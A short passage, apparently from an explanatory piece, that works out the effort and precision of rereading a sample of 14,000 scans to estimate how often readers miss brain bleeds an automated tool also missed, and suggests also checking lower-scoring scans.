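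Over 14,000 scans, that would mean rereading 840 and finding about 42 bleeds that the tool had missed, if the second reader overlooked none. At five minutes each, the work would take 70 hours. The estimated rate at which readers miss such bleeds would be accurate to within about 15 percentage points, enough to tell whether it is nearer 10% or 55%. The estimate could still be too low for all the bleeds the tool misses, since the faintest may get the lowest scores and be the hardest for readers to see. To check, the hospital could also reread a small random sample of lower-scoring scans.
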